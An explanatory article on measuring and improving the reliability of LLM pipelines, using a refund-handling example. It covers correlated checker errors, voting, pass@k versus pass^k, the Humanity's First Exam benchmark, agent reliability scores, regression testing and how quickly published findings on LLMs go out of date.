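Escalating to a person is the best response when an error would be serious and no program can supply the answer. At three minutes per reply, reviewing the 670 flagged replies would take about 34 hours, compared with 500 hours for all 10,000. The reviewer needs the customer's message, the delivery record and access to every policy. A reviewer who sees only what the drafting stage received may approve the same mistake.

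### When the checker shares the writer's mistakes

A second model can fail in the same way as a human reviewer with too little information, or because it learned the same false belief in training. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

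Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 10% and their errors are independent, 1% of false claims get past both. With a correlation of 0.36, 4.2% get past both, so the second model misses 42% of the first one's errors instead of 10%.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models and found that choosing a checker from a different model family helped less than people often assume. With one method of reading the models' internal activations, the error correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the rate of shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Using a more accurate checker can help more than using one from a different family. In the example above, lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces shared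 errors from 4.2% to 3.3%, while halving the checker's error rate reduces them to 2.9%.

The researchers also describe a way to find some of these errors without knowing the right answers. The shop could ask the checker separately whether "This customer qualifies for a refund" and "This customer does not qualify for a refund" are true. If it accepts both, it has made a mistake. The test cannot detect a mistake when the checker accepts the false statement and rejects the true one.

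Adding more judges brings quickly diminishing returns. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one text implied another. Their average correlation was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. Some of these errors may be matters of opinion, because the answer counted as right was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed.

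A panel of judges can still be worthwhile. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges, each a combination of model and prompt, to label products in online shops. The panel did better than every individual judge, even though its 21 votes were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new prompt for the same model helped less than adding a different model.

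Shared errors may not disappear as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLM judges and a different kind of automated judge often made the same mistakes, perhaps because both applied the grading rules too literally.

A checker that uses the same model as the writer can still catch a random slip, such as a miscounted date, because it may count correctly on a second attempt. It is likely to miss a falsehood learned in training or an error that follows from the documents. The same model with every policy in its context would probably be better at catching the wrongful refusal than a different model with only the cancellation policy.

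### Voting on very small steps

If errors are mostly random, a pipeline can reduce them by repeating a step and taking a vote. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

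They gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small and now old model. Each call received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and produced one move and the new position. The software repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a single call is right with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance that the right one wins is:

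P(right) = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If each call is right 99.9% of the time, the chance of a million correct moves in a row without voting is practically zero. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes reduces the error rate to about one in a million per move, which gives a 35% chance of finishing without an error. A lead of three reduces the error rate to about one in a billion and raises that chance to 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three, and the system completed the puzzle with no errors.

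The steps have to be small because voting depends on matching answers. At 99.9% accuracy per move, a call that had to produce 5,000 moves would get them all right less than 1% of the time, and its wrong answers would rarely match. A program can also compare two moves exactly, whereas two correct refund emails will almost always differ in wording.

The formula also assumes that votes fail independently. In a trial that ran 10,000 moves twice, no move went wrong both times, but in the full puzzle one move needed 18 rounds of voting. The researchers discarded and requested again any reply that was too long or had the wrong format, because such replies were more often wrong. When they instead repaired the format, more moves had errors in both of the first two votes. A formatting error can thus be a useful sign that a reply is wrong, and constrained decoding would remove that sign.

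The puzzle suited the method unusually well because the prompt already contained a correct strategy. A short ordinary program could also have solved the puzzle. Many business tasks require someone to work out what the steps should be, and voting on each step cannot correct a bad plan.

In the refund pipeline, voting could help with the rewritten query. If six queries in ten contain "returned" and four contain "cancelled", voting until one word leads by three would select "returned" 77% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten would raise that to 98%. If the proportions were reversed, requiring a lead of ten would select "cancelled" 98% of the time. A narrower question, such as whether the parcel has arrived, would be easier to answer correctly and to check against the delivery record. Voting on the final draft would come too late if the search had returned only the cancellation policy.

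## Testing reliability before and after release

Repeated runs can improve an answer through voting, but developers also need them to measure how reliable a pipeline is. Two common summaries of these runs give opposite impressions. The metric pass@k is the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts, while pass^k is the share solved in all k attempts.

If each attempt at a task is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that at least one of four attempts is right (pass@4) is 1 − 0.05⁴, or 99.999%. The chance that all four are right (pass^4) is 0.95⁴, or about 81%, so the pipeline fails at least once on nearly one task in five.

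Errors that cluster on particular tasks bring the two measures closer together:

| How the errors are distributed | Right on a single attempt | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task is right 95% of the time | 95% | 99.999% | 81% |
| 90% of tasks are always right, 10% are right half the time | 95% | 99.4% | 91% |
| 95% of tasks are always right, 5% are always wrong | 95% | 95% | 95% |

pass@k is useful when something can pick out the successful attempt, such as a test that runs a piece of code. A customer who asks for a refund gets one reply, so a high pass@4 is little comfort. pass^4 is the chance that four customers with the same problem all get the right answer.

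To estimate either measure, a tester runs each task n times and counts the c runs that were right. Future AGI, a software vendor, gives the standard formula for pass@k, and the formula for pass^k follows the same logic:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With six runs, five of them correct, there are 15 ways to choose four, and 5 of those contain only correct runs. The estimate of pass^4 is therefore 5/15, or 33%. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power gives 48%, but this shortcut overestimates pass^4 on average. For a task with a 50% success rate per run, the true pass^4 is 6%, but the shortcut averages 13% with six runs.

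### Sixteen right answers to an easy question

Google DeepMind released a test based on pass^k in November 2026. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, some with images. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original question (the seed) and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic.

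The main score in Humanity's First Exam is family pass^4. A model passes a family of four prompts only if it answers every prompt correctly in all four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The researchers sampled each prompt six times, so they presumably estimated the score from the possible sets of four attempts out of the six.

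The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on both measures, with 97.8% and 92.4%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% on family pass^4, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

GPT-6.2 Astra gave about 72 wrong answers out of 3,264, and most of these must have fallen in a small number of families. If the errors had been independent, its family pass^4 would have been only 0.978¹⁶, or 70%.

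The researchers also report family pass@4, which measures whether a model could solve a family within four attempts. Across 12 of the models, it ranged from 98.5% to 100%, while family pass^4 ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. Family pass@4 would therefore give a developer little basis for choosing between these models.

These scores do not show how often models fail on ordinary easy questions, because the researchers selected the seeds partly for their difficulty. They tried each candidate four times on five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and kept it only if a model got it wrong at least once. Each seed also had to test a single skill, be easy to explain and solve, and make a failure look absurd. For each seed in the final set, at least three of four human raters answered correctly. The raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt.

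Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31% and miscounted objects for 23%, according to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Since 316 of the 544 prompts contain images, the error rate on those prompts must have been at least about twice the rate on text prompts. A refund pipeline that handles only text would probably do better than the headline scores suggest, but a shop that accepts photographs of damaged goods should take those scores seriously.

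With only 136 families, a score of 92.4% has a margin of error of roughly four or five points. Prompts in one family tend to pass or fail together, so the researchers calculated their margins by resampling whole families. Treating the 544 prompts as independent would have made the scores look more precise than they are.

### Agents that take many steps

Each prompt in Humanity's First Exam needs a single reply. An agent that looks up an order, applies a policy and issues a refund can also vary in what it does along the way. Rabanser and colleagues divide the reliability of such agents into four dimensions, which they measure with 12 scores:

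| Dimension | What the scores measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, take the same actions and use similar resources |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives rewording, tool failures and changes in data format |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates successes from failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

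The score for consistent outcomes is the average over all tasks of:

(2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. A task that fails every time also scores 1, because the score measures only consistency and is separate from the accuracy figure, which measures success.

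Each robustness score is accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. It can miss changes that cancel out. If rewording makes 10 tasks fail and 10 others succeed, accuracy stays the same and the agent gets a perfect score, although 20 customers would have had a different result.

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. An agent that commits a minor violation (severity 0.25) in 10% of tasks scores 0.975, and so does one that commits a very serious violation (severity 1) in 2.5% of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall average because rare but severe failures would be hard to see in it. The example shows that they can also be hard to see in the safety score, so a shop should look at serious violations separately.

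Researchers ran 15 models, the newest from mid-2026, five times on each task from two benchmarks. The 165 GAIA tasks require web browsing and working with files, while τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, including refunds and cancellations. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time and changed the format of the data.

Overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents often solved a task in some runs but not others. They tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

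Most models handled tool failures well but varied widely in how they handled rewording. Newer models' stated confidence was closer to their real success rates. On GAIA, however, their confidence was not noticeably better at separating successes from failures, and a pipeline needs that separation to decide what to send to a person.

Newer models broke fewer rules, but incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation for every model tested. A program that recalculates the amount before any money moves would address these errors.

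The airline results rest on only 26 tasks. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50, such as wrong answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues left those tasks out. This raised the models' accuracy and made them look better calibrated, because some confident, correct answers had been marked wrong under the faulty keys.

### A test for the refund pipeline

Published tests can help a shop choose a model, but they cannot show how its own pipeline will perform. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* says that a well-known test of expert knowledge is almost no help in choosing a model for customer service. It recommends building tests from the tasks the AI will have to do.

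The shop could start with 100 real situations from its customer messages, with personal details removed. Two people who know the policies should use the order record to decide the right outcome for each one, without seeing the pipeline's reply. If they disagree, the policy may be unclear, which changing the pipeline won't fix.

For each situation, the testers then write three variants of the customer's message with the same facts. "I don't want the order any more" could become "I've changed my mind about the headphones that arrived last week." Someone should check that each variant keeps the original meaning, because in several published tests of prompt sensitivity the rewording accidentally changed it.

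The test also needs messages in which changing one fact changes the right answer. For example, the headphones might have arrived 35 days ago or might still be in the warehouse. Without such cases, a pipeline that offered everyone a refund could pass.

Testing 100 situations, with four wordings of each and four runs of each wording, takes 1,600 runs of the whole pipeline. Three of its four stages use an LLM, so this takes 4,800 model calls. The shop can score the results as in Humanity's First Exam, counting a situation as passed only if all 16 replies are right. The average over all 1,600 replies is also worth reporting because it estimates the share of customers who will get a correct answer.

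Repeating the same test situations does not make up for having too few of them. If a system passes all 100 test situations, it could still plausibly fail in as many as 3% of situations overall. A rare but serious kind of error therefore needs its own set of test cases.

The testers should save every stage's output and score the stages as well as the final reply:

| What to score | A correct result for the customer with the headphones |
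|---|---|
| Rewrite | The query describes a delivered item that the customer wants to return |
| Retrieve | The search returns the current returns policy |
| Draft | The reply offers the refund, mentions the 30-day limit and promises nothing the policy leaves out |
| Check | A correct draft passes, and a wrongful refusal does not |
| Whole pipeline | The customer receives a correct reply |

A small test may contain few faulty drafts, so the testers will probably have to add some deliberately to measure how often the last stage misses them.

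### Why tidy inputs give the wrong answer

Developers often test a pipeline stage on inputs they have written themselves. They might write 100 clear queries for the search stage, such as "returns policy for delivered goods", and find that it retrieves the right policy for 98 of them. They might then test the drafting stage with the correct policy already in the context and get 97 good drafts out of 100. Multiplying the two results suggests that about 95% of customers will get a correct reply.

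In live use, the search stage receives the queries that the rewriting stage produces. If 10% of those queries wrongly describe a return as a cancellation, and the search then fetches the wrong policy, only 88% (0.9 × 98%) of customers' messages lead to the right policy. Even if the drafting stage performs as well as it did in its test, only about 86% of customers get a correct reply. Both stage tests were accurate, but neither included the faulty inputs that cause these errors.

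A stage score can also be too low. A strict tester might fail a query for a spelling mistake even though the query still retrieves the right policy.

Saved queries from real runs are better test inputs than invented ones. When a final reply is wrong, testers can replace one stage's output with a correct version and run the later stages again. If correcting the query fixes the reply, the rewriting stage is the first place to look. QUIVER's measures can help testers find where two runs diverge, but someone still has to determine which run was right.

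### Grading the replies

Because reading 1,600 replies takes a long time, many developers have a model grade them. *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research*, a review of more than 2,000 papers from 2020 to 2024, found that researchers increasingly used LLMs as evaluators.

LLM judges can favor text from their own model. Queen and Zou (2026) found in *The shelf life of LLM findings* that this self-preference was stronger in newer models than in those originally studied. A team that compares two drafting models and uses one of them as the judge may therefore pick the wrong one.

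The judge should make fewer mistakes if its task depends less on taste. It could receive the outcome that the two staff members agreed on and decide only whether the reply offers a refund. If the pipeline records its decision in a separate field, an ordinary program can compare that field with the agreed outcome, and that part needs no judge. People should still grade a sample, including replies that passed, to find out how often the judge is wrong.

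Small grading errors affect pass^k much more than they affect an average. Suppose every reply is correct but the judge wrongly fails 2% of them at random. The average score is still 98%, but the chance that all 16 replies for a situation pass is 0.98¹⁶, or about 72%, so a flawless pipeline would seem to fail on more than a quarter of situations. Testers should check the failing replies by hand before attributing the failures to the pipeline.

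### When to run the test again

The shop should repeat the test whenever it changes a prompt, a document, the search program or the model. Software developers call this regression testing, because it checks whether things that used to work still do. A change in one place can cause errors in another. For example, a new policy on gifts might rank above the returns policy in the search results when a customer asking about a return mentions a birthday.

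Changing a policy can also change the right answers. If the shop shortened its return period from 30 days to 14, a customer who received the headphones 25 days ago would no longer qualify for a refund, and a pipeline that correctly refused one would fail the old test.

A newer model may do worse on a particular task. Liu reports in *Robustness Over Time* that one version of GPT-3.5 performed worse on hallucination tests than both the version before it and the version after it. That model is old, but Claude Opus 4.7's false alarms about citations rose between May and September, which suggests that hosted models still change. Rerunning the tests on a schedule can detect such changes even when the shop has altered nothing.

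Comparing averages can miss new failures. If 90 situations passed before an update and 92 pass after it, the update might have fixed 8 and broken 6. A split of 8 to 6 could easily be chance, so the test gives no good reason to believe the new version is better overall. The 6 new failures are still worth reading because they may share a cause, such as a new rule in the prompt that the model applies to the wrong customers. Running the unchanged pipeline twice before the update shows how many results differ by chance alone.

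How good the results must be depends on how the output is used. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful when someone reviews its work but unacceptable when it runs on its own. The shop could therefore start by having staff approve every reply, then let the pipeline answer alone only the kinds of request for which it has met a limit set in advance.

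Testing continues after release because customers will write messages that the test set doesn't cover. Staff could label a random sample of live replies each month, along with complaints and decisions that a person overturned. If 6 replies in a random sample of 300 are wrong, the true error rate is probably between just under 1% and just over 4%. Complaints cannot replace the random sample, since a customer who wrongly receives a refund is unlikely to complain. Each confirmed error should go into the test set, together with several rewordings of the message that caused it.

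### How long findings about LLMs last

Developers often design prompts and checks around published findings, but many of these findings are about models that no longer exist. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) cites an April 2026 paper that compared doctoral students with generative AI in general but tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

Queen and Zou measured how quickly findings about LLMs go out of date. They repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited claims on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each claim, they fitted a trend in the effect's size over the models' release dates and compared the trend's value in September 2026 with the effect in the original paper. They called a claim expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained.

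By that standard, 44% of the claims had expired and another 34% had weakened, while 16% persisted and 6% had become stronger. Most of the claims had expired or weakened substantially within 15 months of publication. Several of them concern faults that matter in pipelines:

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Models fabricate citations | Expired |
| Models miss facts in the middle of a long context | Expired |
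| Models abandon correct answers when challenged | Expired |
| Models do worse when instructions arrive over several turns | Weakened |
| Models invent names of software packages | Weakened |
| LLM judges prefer longer answers | Weakened |
| LLM judges prefer their own model's output | Strengthened |

The claim that LLMs fabricate citations goes back to a 2023 paper in which 55% of the works ChatGPT cited were fake. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated citations when given the same prompts, though some other models still did.

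A fault can persist after the claim about it is marked "expired". If the effect is the share of fake citations, the claim would expire once that share had fallen from 55% to 11%, which is still far too high for a law firm. The verdict also describes a trend across many models, and a single model can remain well above that trend. A business that uses a small, cheap model should test for the old faults itself.

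Famous findings may also fade faster than others. A claim often becomes widely cited because the first result was dramatic, and dramatic results tend to shrink on replication. Developers hear about well-known failures and can train against them. The 44% therefore may not apply to little-studied faults, and even for famous ones, the sample of only 50 claims gives a margin of error of about 14 points.

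### What happens to a test that never changes

A fixed test allows fair comparisons between versions, but it becomes less informative with age. If the shop builds its test from messages its first model got wrong, later models may pass them all while failing on messages the first model handled well. The scores would then rise faster than the quality of the service. The seeds in Humanity's First Exam have the same weakness, since the researchers chose them with models from the first half of 2026. Google is running a public competition to find new questions that current models get wrong.

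A benchmark's answers can also go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines how fixed tests of factual accuracy fall behind both the world and newer models. A model can lose a point on such a test for giving the current fact.

A developer who keeps adjusting a prompt until it passes the same 100 situations may fit it to those situations alone. Publishing test questions creates a similar problem, because they can end up in training data. Humanity's First Exam keeps 432 of its 544 prompts private for this reason.

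The shop could keep one set of test situations fixed, to notice when something stops working, and draw another set from recent messages for each major release. It should run both the old and new versions on the recent set. If the old version scored 94% on last month's messages and the new one scores 90% on this month's, the drop may be due to harder messages.

Remedies also need retesting when the model changes, because a check that was worthwhile with an old model may take more work than it saves with a new one. In the example with 10,000 replies, 27% of the check's alarms were true. If a better model halved the error rate, only 15% would be true, and the staff who review the alarms would do nearly as much work to find half as many errors.
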